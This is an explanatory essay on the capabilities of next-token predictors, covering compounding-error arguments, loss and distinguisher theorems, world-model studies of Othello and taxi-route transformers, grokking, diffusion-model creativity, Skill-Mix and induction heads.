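The claim that transformers without written steps cannot follow the cups for lists of every length depends on a standard conjecture about circuits. The positive results in the last two rows assume an idealised transformer. Its numbers gain digits slowly as the text grows, its attention is spread evenly over the tokens it selects, no position can attend to itself, and the rescaling of numbers between layers is slightly more flexible than usual. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites later work by Li and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion for numbers with a fixed number of digits, so the growing precision does not seem to be essential. A larger gap is that Merrill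 and Sabharwal prove only that suitable parameters exist, and training might never find them.

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which a linear predictor learns to approximate that function. A linear predictor scores each possible next token by a weighted sum over the tokens so far, and is far simpler than a transformer. The theorem requires that the training texts spell out the intermediate steps of the calculation and that the predictor always select the highest-scoring token instead of sampling.

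A single weighted sum cannot compute whether an odd number of switches in a chosen group are on. But when the predictor picks the top-scoring token, it makes a definite decision that the next sum can use as an input. With enough of these decisions in a row, the predictor can reproduce any computer circuit. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task requires its length complexity. For the switch task, this grows only with the logarithm of the number of switches.

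In the same paper, Malach trained a small network without attention to multiply four-digit numbers, using examples with the working written out. The network trained on three quarters of all possible pairs and was tested on pairs from the remaining quarter. It got 96.9% of the test products exactly right. GPT-4 scored 5.3% in another paper, though it was a general-purpose model and Malach's network could only multiply. Since Malach's network had not seen the test pairs in training, it must have learned a procedure that works for new pairs.

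Malach also trained a linear model on simple children's stories. It often wrote grammatical sentences, but they did not always make sense together, such as "Then, she heard a noise. It was a nearby tree." So even a very simple predictor can write grammatical sentences one token at a time, but the quality of the predictor still matters a great deal. The theorem's main weakness as an account of real models is that it requires training data with the steps worked out. Most published writing leaves out the abandoned drafts and side calculations, so training on it provides few complete examples of how people reached the finished work.

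Writing out intermediate steps lets a model do more computation in sequence than its layers allow in a single prediction. When it works through a puzzle before answering, it can try a value, find a contradiction and try another, for longer than it could within one prediction. This does not make every problem manageable. If no efficient method for factoring exists, no reasonable amount of intermediate text will let a model factor very large numbers.

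### The compounding-error argument

Longer texts also give a model more chances to go wrong. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, has argued that this dooms models that write one token at a time. Let *e* be the probability that any given token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

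$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

At 99% accuracy per token, a 40-token answer is fully correct about 67% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 96% of the time. But even at 99.9%, a 5,000-token answer is fully correct less than 1% of the time. Better training can lower the error rate per token, *e*, but as long as *e* stays above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly contain an error.

The algebra is sound, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses the interview in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

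The assumption of a constant error rate doesn't hold for the spreadsheet formula. The closing bracket is almost impossible to get wrong, whereas picking the column to add up takes some understanding of the request. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate error rates for a small group of "key" tokens, which depend on distant parts of the text, and for all the others. It cites a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key tokens. If key tokens went wrong 1% of the time and the others never did, a text of 1,000 tokens would have about 90 risky ones and a 40% chance of being fully correct, compared with 0.004% if every token carried a 1% risk.

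That is a large improvement, but it does not refute LeCun's argument. If 9% of tokens are key tokens however long the text is, the probability of a correct text still falls exponentially, though more slowly. The exponential decline would be avoided only if key tokens became rarer as texts got longer. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that they do, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. They concede that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on a single set of tasks.

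Errors are not independent, because each token depends on the earlier ones. If a model writing a spreadsheet formula mistakes column D for the column of amounts, it will probably build the rest of the formula around that mistake. For a given average error rate, this clustering leaves more texts free of errors. If 1% of tokens are wrong but the errors come in runs of about ten, a new run starts at only about one token in a thousand, and about 96% of 40-token answers contain no error, compared with 67% if errors were independent. The failures are worse, though, because the text remains fluent and consistent while the model builds on a false step.

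Clustering also suggests a stronger version of LeCun's argument. During pretraining, a model predicts the next token of text that a person wrote, but when it writes, it continues its own text, mistakes included. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it could make errors *more* frequent after the first one. If a chess commentary falsely reports that White has lost a queen, the likely continuation treats the queen as lost, because human commentators rarely get this wrong. Cao and Vempala's main theorem is somewhat reassuring, because it limits how far a well-trained model of one type can depart from human text over a stretch of a given length.

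The last assumption, that errors are permanent, is the most important of the three. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the worry behind this assumption, that a model writing left to right must commit at each step and cannot easily revisit earlier decisions. The loop never deletes a token, but a model can correct an error in later text, for example by writing that column D holds months, so the amounts must be in C. Suppose text that is on track has a 1% chance of going off track at each token, and text that is off track has a 10% chance of getting back. The chance of being on track then settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, instead of falling towards zero as the text gets longer.

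Whether correcting earlier mistakes helps depends on which parts of the output have to be right. In a page of working, only the conclusion counts, so a retracted mistake does no harm. But a formula that the user pastes straight into a spreadsheet cell has to be right in every character. A language model can handle such a task by reasoning first, where it can still correct mistakes, and writing the formula at the end. Miranda proposes to test whether an error model that allows for recovery fits real systems better than LeCun's formula, particularly when a program checks each step and lets the system try again, but reports no results yet.

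Errors do accumulate on some tasks. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 long, repetitive tasks with a single right answer, such as arithmetic. They argue that small inaccuracies in attention add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. A formula with two adjustable numbers, roughly a noise level and a count of plausible wrong tokens, predicted accuracy well on most tasks. They also reduced the errors by rewording the prompt. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), a sequel to the paper by Arbuzov and colleagues, re-examines the studies that found the steepest declines in accuracy. It concludes that the declines depended mainly on features such as the number of facts a task combines, and much less on the number of tokens itself.

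LeCun's formula fits creative writing least well, because a story has no fixed set of correct answers. A wrong digit in arithmetic stays wrong whatever tokens follow, but later text can make an odd choice in a story part of the plot. If a character unexpectedly opens an umbrella indoors, for example, the next paragraph can mention a leaking roof.

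## What a model must learn to predict text well

A model can greatly lower its log loss by learning which tokens are common and which tend to follow others. Much of the remaining loss comes from tokens that depend on what the text is about. To predict these better, the model has to use information about the situation the text describes.

The spreadsheet formula has such a token just after `=SUMIFS(`, where the column to add up belongs. Losses at a single token are easiest to compare in bits, which use logarithms to base 2. A probability of one half costs one bit, and a probability of one quarter costs two. Suppose one model has learned the syntax of SUMIFS but not how to use column headers, so it gives B, C and D a probability of one third each. Another model matches the headers to the request and gives C a probability of 95%. Since C is correct, their losses at this token are

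$$-\log_2\tfrac{1}{3}\approx 1.58\text{ bits}\qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log_2 0.95\approx 0.07\text{ bits}$$

Giving one column a high probability lowers the average loss only if that column is usually right. If the second model splits its other 5% evenly between B and D, its loss is 5.3 bits when either is the right column. If C is right 95% of the time, the average loss is about 0.34 bits, roughly a fifth of the loss from guessing. If C were right only half the time, the average would be 2.7 bits, which is worse than guessing.

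Cao and Vempala state the general relation behind this example. Let *p* be the training distribution over texts of *n* tokens, and *q* the distribution over texts that the model produces. Then

$$n\,L(q)=H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy, *H(p)*, is the average loss over a whole text for a predictor whose probabilities exactly match the training distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D(p‖q)*, is the extra loss when the model's probabilities differ from that distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

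The diarist's three entries about rain and snow, with probabilities of 40%, 10% and 50%, have an entropy of 1.36 bits. A model that treats the entries as equally likely has an average loss of 1.58 bits. The difference of 0.22 bits is the model's divergence from the true probabilities, and it is the only part of the loss that training can remove. More generally, training can lower the loss only by bringing the model's probabilities closer to those of the process that produced the texts.

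### Why a stored list cannot cover the cases

A model could in principle get the column right by storing every sheet and request with its formula, but a rough count gives hundreds of trillions of cases. If columns B, C and D can have any three different headers from 500 common ones, there are 500 × 499 × 498, or about 124 million, arrangements. If the sheet can also have 1,000 different lengths and each of the two conditions can take 50 values, the total is about 310 trillion, not counting different wordings of the request.

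Even if each of the 334 billion tokens in the Pile, Pythia's training set, were a complete spreadsheet example, the collection would cover about one case in 900. Larger collections don't solve the problem, because each new text adds one example, while two more columns multiply the number of cases by about 250,000. But one short rule covers every case: find the header that names the quantity to add up, and write the letter of its column.

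The count rules out a complete list, but it doesn't prove that a model has learned the rule. The model might instead rely on a shortcut such as "amounts are usually in column C". If amounts are in C in 60% of the training sheets and in B or D in 20% each, this shortcut gives an average loss of 1.37 bits at the column letter. Reading the headers would reduce the loss by another bit. But if amounts are in C 99% of the time, the shortcut gives an average loss of only 0.09 bits, so reading the headers would help little. What a model learns therefore depends on how varied its training texts are, and a model with a low loss on ordinary sheets may still fail on an unusual one.

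### How faults in longer passages show up in the loss

Log loss is an average over single tokens, whereas a user cares whether a whole formula works or a whole paragraph makes sense. Cao and Vempala's main theorem connects the two. It concerns programs called distinguishers. A distinguisher *d* receives a text so far and the next *k* tokens, and outputs 1 if it finds a fault and 0 if it doesn't. For example, it might check whether all the ranges in a formula have the same length. The researchers compare how often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations and for the real continuations of the same openings. The difference, averaged over all positions in the texts, is the distinguisher's advantage *a*:

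$$a=\Pr(d=1\mid \text{model's next } k \text{ tokens})-\Pr(d=1\mid \text{real next } k \text{ tokens})$$

If a distinguisher has advantage *a* against a model *q*, then there is a somewhat larger model *q′* whose loss per token is lower by at least a fixed amount:

$$L(q')\le L(q)-\frac{a^2}{4k}$$

The proof constructs the better model by dividing the text into blocks of *k* tokens, multiplying by *e*<sup>−*a*</sup> the probability of every block the distinguisher flags, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Real text contains fewer flagged blocks than the model's text, so real text gains probability on average. The gain per block grows with *a*², and a text of *n* tokens has about *n/k* blocks, which is why *k* appears in the denominator.

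Suppose a program flags 12% of the model's 20-token continuations and 2% of the real ones. Then *a* is 0.1, *k* is 20, and the loss can fall by at least 0.01/80 = 0.000125 per token, in natural-logarithm units. Over a text of 1,000 tokens this adds up to 0.125, so the improved model typically gives the real text about 13% more probability. A fault that a program can easily detect may therefore make only a very small difference to the average loss.

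This works even if nobody knows the distinguisher. Suppose training finds the model with the lowest possible loss for its size, and a slightly larger size would lower the loss by less than 0.000125. Then no distinguisher below a certain size can have an advantage above 0.1, because the construction would use it to build a slightly larger model whose loss is lower by at least 0.000125. A model that gives 50,000 tokens equal probability has a loss of about 10.8, and loss can't fall below zero, so it can fall by 0.000125 at most about 87,000 times. Cao and Vempala therefore choose the model size at random from a large enough range that the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 90%.

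The theorem does not fully explain today's models. It covers recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a working memory forward, but not transformers. It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a given network size, which the small steps of ordinary training may not do. The running time of the network that meets the guarantee may grow exponentially with the length of the passage. The theorem also does not establish how much training text is needed.

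The theorem is also weak for rare skills, because the advantage is an average over all positions in all texts. If a fault gives an advantage of 0.1 in spreadsheet formulas but formulas occur at only one position in 1,000, the average advantage is 0.0001. The guaranteed fall in loss is then about one ten-billionth per token, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about formulas unless the training texts contain many of them.

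Even where the guarantee applies, it ensures only that the model's output resembles the training distribution. If people choose the wrong column in 2% of their formulas, a model that matched them perfectly would do so at the same rate.

### Predicting an inventive author

Resembling the training distribution may still be hard, because inventive people wrote some of its texts. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued that predicting what a person will write can be much harder than writing something equally good. He gave the example of someone who makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Anyone can invent such nonsense, but a predictor would need extraordinary insight into the speaker to give "mongo" a probability of 20% after the first three words. Similarly, an author may spend days on a passage, while a model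 has to predict each token of it within a fixed number of layers.

In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky explained that he was answering the claim that a system trained on human text has no reason to learn abilities humans lack. His argument works against that claim because the loss keeps falling as predictions improve, even after the predictor becomes as capable as the author.

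*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, applies the same reasoning to invention. It describes an interview transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks in silence, then answers. The text before the answer doesn't include the professor's reasoning, and if the answer is new to physics, no earlier text contains the answer either. A model that reliably predicted such answers would therefore have to be able to work them out at least as well as the professor.

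This also weakens the sceptic's third premise, because a new idea is the likely continuation when the text so far shows that an inventive physicist is about to speak. But the argument applies only to a model that predicts such answers reliably, and it does not show that training produces such a model.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who replied to Yudkowsky, agreed that performance on the task isn't capped at human level, but objected that we can learn little about a system from the ideal solution to the task it attempts. He noted that some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and we can't infer much about their abilities from that. A network has limited resources, and it would waste them by trying to predict things like random slips of the tongue. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, compared this to a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move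 in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games hasn't broken it, so we can't judge that program's ability from the difficulty of perfect play.

Real training can still reward partial progress. Suppose the professor's answer is one of 1,000 that a well-read student would find plausible. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all of them has a loss of about 10 bits over the tokens that identify the answer. If it learns enough physics to narrow the 1,000 answers to ten, the loss falls to about 3.3 bits. If it then samples an answer, it will produce the professor's about one time in ten. A model can therefore sometimes write a new and correct answer long before it can predict such answers reliably.

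Christiano distinguished two ways a model can reason. It can reason in order to predict what a person would say, or it can reason *by* predicting what a person would say. In the second case, the model writes the kind of steps that people write when they work through a problem, and these lead to correct conclusions for the same reason they do when people write them. He expected this to be more useful for most practical tasks. Kulveit made the related point that when a person repeatedly makes the same kind of error, the simplest way to predict it is often to reproduce the process that causes it.

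The incentive to learn physics from such a transcript is also diluted, because log loss weights every token equally. Ward A, another participant in the discussion, gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People care whether a model can supply the country, but log loss gives the same weight to predicting "rainy" after "It was a". *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) makes a similar distinction for whole models. A model's loss on new text follows a regular formula based on the number of parameters and the amount of training data, but its scores on reasoning tests are much harder to infer from that formula.

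Some critics deny that even very accurate prediction could lead to knowledge of the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to predict their messages. They argued that it could never grasp what the messages mean, because it has never encountered the things they refer to. Gomes and Shyam reply that people also learn about most things indirectly, and that centuries of writing and research have tied texts closely to the world. Regardless of whether a model grasps meaning, a spreadsheet user mainly needs it to track what each column contains. Researchers can test for this tracking by examining a network's internal workings.

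### What small networks keep track of

The easiest cases to study are artificial ones, where researchers know exactly what produced the text. Imagine a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats the cycle forever. A reader who starts in the middle has to work out the position in the cycle from the digits. If the first two digits are 0 and 1, the random digit must come next. If they are 1 and 0, two positions are equally likely. The next digit is a coin toss in both cases, but the digit after it isn't:

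| First two digits | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | 50% | 25% |

A belief state is the set of probabilities the reader assigns to the machine's possible current positions. A predictor that ignored the difference between these two belief states would predict the next digit equally well but do worse on the one after it. Training on one token at a time can therefore reward keeping information about the more distant future. The argument is strongest for recurrent networks, which can't go back to earlier tokens as a transformer can. A transformer could in theory work out the machine's position again at each step.

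In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of similar machines and looked for the belief states in the transformers' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. One machine had three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that an ideal predictor would pass through form a fractal. A linear formula applied to the activations produced the same fractal. The formula still worked when the researchers fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern disappeared.

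The other machine printed two random digits and then a third that depended on whether the first two differed. An ideal predictor for it has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token distribution. Distances between the transformer's internal states matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-token distributions much less well (R² = 0.31). This suggests that the transformer kept distinctions between belief states that it didn't need for predicting the next token.

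These machines had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. The full set of belief states for ordinary language would not fit into a network's activations, so a language model would have to compress it. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the transformer used the belief states to make predictions or merely contained them.

### Good predictions from bad maps

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers, known as Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello, a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. The networks never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet they learned to predict legal moves. A probe, a small separate program trained to read a network's activations, could also recover the position of the pieces. Othello-GPT became a standard example of a network that learns about a world from sequences alone.

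Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed that making legal moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the state of the board. They described a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

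Stricter tests compare the continuations a model allows after different openings. If two openings lead to the same position, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should allow at least one continuation after one opening that it rules out after the other. Older tests had shown hardly any difference between two Othello networks, one trained on artificially generated games and the other on championship games. On both of the stricter tests, the first did well and the second did poorly. When forced to make unusual legal moves, the first went on playing almost perfectly, while the second failed at once.

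Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern with taxi routes in Manhattan. They trained some transformers on shortest routes and others on random walks through the streets. Each route was written as an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "southwest". The street map has 4,580 intersections, which gives about 21 million pairs of origin and destination. The model trained on shortest routes saw 2.9 million of them. It found the true shortest route for 97% of the test pairs, and it could not have looked up these answers because none of its training routes connected those pairs.

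The researchers then introduced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table gives the share of routes that stayed valid and reached their destination:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

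The model with excellent routes was thus poor at recovering from a wrong turn. The random-walk model handled wrong turns much better, but it failed the test with two openings to the same position about half the time. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map included impossible streets and nonexistent flyovers. They concluded that none of the models had learned the true map.

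Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute this for the random-walk model in their September preprint, *World Modeling in Transformers*. They found an accurate map in the model's activations. At 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. They also tested whether the model used this information. In 200 trials, they edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection next to its destination. The model then chose the correct turn from the new intersection 93% of the time, and never did so without the edit.

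Beckmann and colleagues traced most of the illegal turns to errors in how the model represents the current position. The model stores about 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. On long rides that are still far from the destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the current position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can override it. When they strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a hard detour test rose from 63% to 72%. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so a weak position signal explains only some of the failures.

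The preprint also supports part of Vafa and colleagues' conclusion. In the model trained on shortest routes, the researchers could read the position with 90% accuracy at only 12.7% of intersections. They found that the variety of the training routes mattered more than the model's size or the exact training objective. In one training run on random walks, a smaller model first learned to group together intersections that allow the same turns, and only later learned to tell them apart. Vafa and others had reported in 2025 that sequence models tend to form such groups, and saw this as a weakness. Beckmann and colleagues think it can help, because a model that confuses two intersections with the same exits will still make a legal turn.

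Large language models can also answer well without tracking a situation consistently. Vafa and colleagues tested several of them on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave conflicting answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 is now old, so its score is a poor guide to current models.

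The taxi results suggest that a language model will track a situation better if its training texts include many unusual cases and recoveries from mistakes. Human writing contains some of both, but published work mostly resembles the shortest routes because it leaves out abandoned drafts. Online help forums are closer to the random walks, since people post broken formulas from all kinds of odd spreadsheets and others explain how to fix them.

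## How learned parts are combined into things not in the training data

In June 2026, Zhu Liang posted on the social network X that it was "mathematically true" that language models cannot have new ideas. Zhu reasoned that training only pushes them towards lower loss and higher rewards. Gary Marcus (2026), a psychologist and longtime critic of language models, replied that this was too strong. He thought truly novel ideas from these models were surely rare but doubted that any mathematics proved them impossible. He added that the training objective and the outputs are different.

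A mathematical statement close to Zhu's claim is correct, but it concerns only the loss on texts in the training data.

### Loss on old texts and loss on new ones

Suppose ten of the diarist's entries are collected, and they happen to be "Rain fell" four times and "Snow fell" six times. The distribution with the lowest possible loss on these entries gives "Rain fell" a probability of 40% and "Snow fell" 60%. It gives "Rain stopped" no probability, although the diarist writes that on one day in ten. A program that samples from this distribution can only produce entries already in the collection. For any finite set of texts, the distribution with the lowest possible loss likewise reproduces only those texts, at the rates they occur in the set.

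This distribution gives any new entry a probability of zero. When the diarist first writes "Rain stopped", the loss is therefore the negative logarithm of zero, which is infinite. A model that gave "Rain stopped" a probability of 5% would have a slightly higher loss on the ten old entries and a far lower one on the eleventh. To give reasonable probabilities to new sentences in ordinary text, a model needs rules that hold beyond its training examples, such as the rule that rain can stop as well as fall.

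Developers want a low loss on new texts, and they hold some texts back from training to measure it. In pretraining, the training loss is also closer to the loss on new texts than it may seem. A model typically trains on most of its texts only once or a few times, so many are still new to it when the training program computes the loss on them.

The training loss measures a model's predictions only on its training texts, so it doesn't determine how the model responds to a new request. A user might ask about the March figures in a spreadsheet made this morning. No training text begins with that spreadsheet and question, so the training loss is the same whether the model answers with the right formula, a wrong one or something irrelevant. Minimising the training loss therefore doesn't rule out a new answer to a new request.

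François Fleuret, a machine-learning researcher, answered the low-loss objection by arguing that a model learns the probability distribution of texts written by people who had new ideas. A model that matched this distribution perfectly would therefore have new ideas too. Like the argument about the physics professor's answer, this covers only a perfect match. A real network might match people's routine sentences well and their rare inventions badly. How well it handles cases it never saw depends on what it learned from the ones it saw in training.

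### A network that stopped memorising

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out almost completely how one small network moved from storing answers to computing them. The network learned modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, but with 113 numbers instead of 12. For example, 55 + 71 = 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and the count starts again from zero at 113 (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025).

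The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no information about their order or size. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others, as a stored table of answers would. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late rise in accuracy "grokking".

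The finished network represents each number as an angle on a circle. It combines the angles of *a* and *b* to get the angle of their sum, and then gives every possible answer *c* a score that is approximately

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Here the α<sub>k</sub> are positive weights, and *k* takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each *k* is a frequency, the number of turns made around the circle in counting from 0 to 113. Counting past 113 works because a whole number of turns leads back to the same point. For the right answer, every cosine equals 1. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that was wrong by 8 would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the cosines together singles out the right answer.

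Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies from its output, and improved slightly when they removed nearly everything else.

They could then follow how the method developed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, the circular method formed gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers, so the improvement looked sudden even though the method behind it had developed gradually.

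The table and the circular method fit the training pairs equally well, so log loss alone does not explain this change. The training program also used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step, so a parameter stays large only if the updates that reduce the loss keep enlarging it. The circular method needs smaller parameters than the table, so weight decay favoured it. Without weight decay or something with a similar effect, the networks never grokked this task. With enough training pairs there was no delay, and the losses on seen and unseen pairs fell together.

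*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. This explanation predicted that a network could also lose its general method, for instance after further training on too few examples, and experiments confirmed it. The review also reports grokking in tasks other than arithmetic.

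The network's answers to unseen pairs were new to it, but the rules of addition completely determined them. Nanda and colleagues also caution that larger models use many more circuits for much harder tasks, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work. Their case disproves the claim that a network with almost no training loss can only repeat its examples, but it doesn't show how often language models learn rules this clean.

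### Mosaics of training images

Researchers can study novelty more closely in image generators, because they can compare a theory's predictions with individual pictures. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. It learns to do this during training by removing noise added to real images.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) starts with the image version of the diary problem. If a diffusion model solved its training task perfectly, it would compare the whole noisy image with every training image at each step and move it towards the ones it most likely came from. As the image got closer to one original, the model would move it more strongly towards that original, until it had reproduced it exactly. So these models can make something far from their training images only by failing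 to reach their objective. Some do reach it in part. *Why diffusion models in generative AI don't memorize*, from the Paris physics laboratory LPENS, describes a phase in which models reproduce images they have already seen.

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which adjust each pixel at each step using only a window of pixels around it and treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image. With these two built-in limits, the best the networks can do is match every small patch to some training patch, which can come from any training image and any position in it. The result is a mosaic of training patches that fit their neighbours.

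In the simplest case, the training set has two images, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner could produce only those two, but a learner that sees only a window of 3 by 3 pixels around each pixel can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel matches the majority color in its window. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

The theory's formulas require no training, apart from measuring how the window size changes between the early and late steps. Given the same starting noise, they predicted the individual images that trained networks produced. On four collections of small pictures of digits, clothes, objects and faces, the best match had a median r² of at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

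This precision does not carry over to text, because language models usually produce tokens in order instead of removing noise, and their attention can use the whole text instead of a small window. Even among image generators, the match was weaker for a network with attention, with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory in which the model only memorises. That network often turned the predicted mosaic into a recognisable object, and Kamb and Ganguli have no full theory of how attention does this.

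The closest counterpart in text is the trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. It too joins fragments from different sources so that each fits its neighbours, and its output becomes incoherent within a sentence or two. The stochastic parrots paper's phrase "haphazardly stitching together" describes it well. The more general lesson does apply to language models. A system can produce new things because something prevents it from fitting its examples exactly, even though its objective doesn't reward novelty. Weight decay had a similar role in Nanda and colleagues' network.

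### More combinations than texts

A transformer that can use its whole text might combine larger parts than patches, such as a style, a form of argument and a topic. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) proposes a reason to expect this. In its theory, each piece of text involves a random set of basic skills, such as understanding a metaphor or following an inference, and a model lowers its loss on the piece by handling those skills. Arora and Goyal then use the known relation between a model's size and its loss to estimate how competence extends from single skills to sets of skills.

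Suppose, as a simplification, that a model handles each skill correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent. It then handles four skills together about 66% of the time. If training cuts the error rate for each skill from 10% to 2.5%, the model handles four together 90% of the time, as well as it used to handle one. The training data doesn't need to include any text that combines those four skills. In the full theory, roughly speaking, making a model ten times larger doubles the number of skills it can combine at a given level of competence. The theory does not specify what combining skills involves, so it needed a practical test.

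*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, 2023) tests whether a model can combine skills. It picks *k* skills at random from a list of 101, adds one of 100 uncommon topics, and asks the model for a text of at most *k* − 1 sentences that shows all the skills. One task was to write about duelling using a metaphor, some everyday physics, a self-serving bias and a statistical syllogism, which applies a generalisation to a single case. GPT-4's duellist declared victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground", claimed to be nimble like most duellists of his reputation, and said that only uneven ground could defeat him. The answer was one sentence too long, but GPT-4 corrected this when asked to check it. The researchers needed more than seven minutes on average for tasks of this size.

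The table shows the share of tasks on which GPT-4, as grader, gave a model full marks in at least one of three attempts. The strict version left out 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text named.

| Skills to combine | GPT-4, standard | GPT-4, strict | GPT-3.5, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 40% |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 4% |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | 0% |
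| 6 | 29% | 8% | not tested |

A list of 1,000 skills would contain about 8 trillion sets of five. A collection of 50 billion sentences could cover at most one set in 165, even if every sentence showed a different one. Because the actual list was much shorter, Yu and colleagues needed a finer estimate. If an average skill appears in a share *p<sub>s</sub>* of sentences, an average topic in a share *p<sub>t</sub>*, and the collection has *L* sentences, then the expected number of training examples for one combination is at most about

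$$p_s^{\,k}\;p_t\;L$$

From RedPajama, an open collection of training texts, they estimated upper limits of 0.0144, 0.0022 and 50 billion for these quantities. With these limits, at most 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill combinations should occur in the collection. GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of the five-skill combinations and 8% of the six-skill ones, so at least five in twelve of its five-skill successes and nearly all of its six-skill successes were new combinations.

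The result for five skills is fragile. The formula assumes that skills occur independently, but the researchers could check this only for pairs. If some skills tend to appear together, their combinations would be more common than the formula estimates. For six skills, the combinations would have to be about 80 times as common as estimated to account for all the successes. Both results also rely on RedPajama as a substitute for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published, and on GPT-4's grading of its own answers. The researchers checked samples of the grades by hand, but they also found that models tended to give higher grades to others in their own family.

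Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had gone beyond "stochastic parrot" behaviour, which they took to mean using only combinations found in the training data. Emily Bender's phrase always covered new arrangements of old pieces, so new combinations alone don't refute it. The texts also had to make sense, stay on topic and use every skill properly within a few sentences, which is stronger evidence against haphazard stitching.

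### Copying from the request

The column letters and the word "North" in the SUMIFS answer come from the request. Using information or examples in the prompt without changing the parameters is called in-context learning.

The best-understood mechanism for combining learned parts is a copying circuit made of two attention heads. An attention head is one of several units that carry out attention in a transformer layer. The head in the earlier layer marks each position with the token just before it. The head in the later layer, called an induction head, finds earlier positions whose mark matches the current token and raises the probability of the tokens at those positions. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the circuit makes B more likely to come next.

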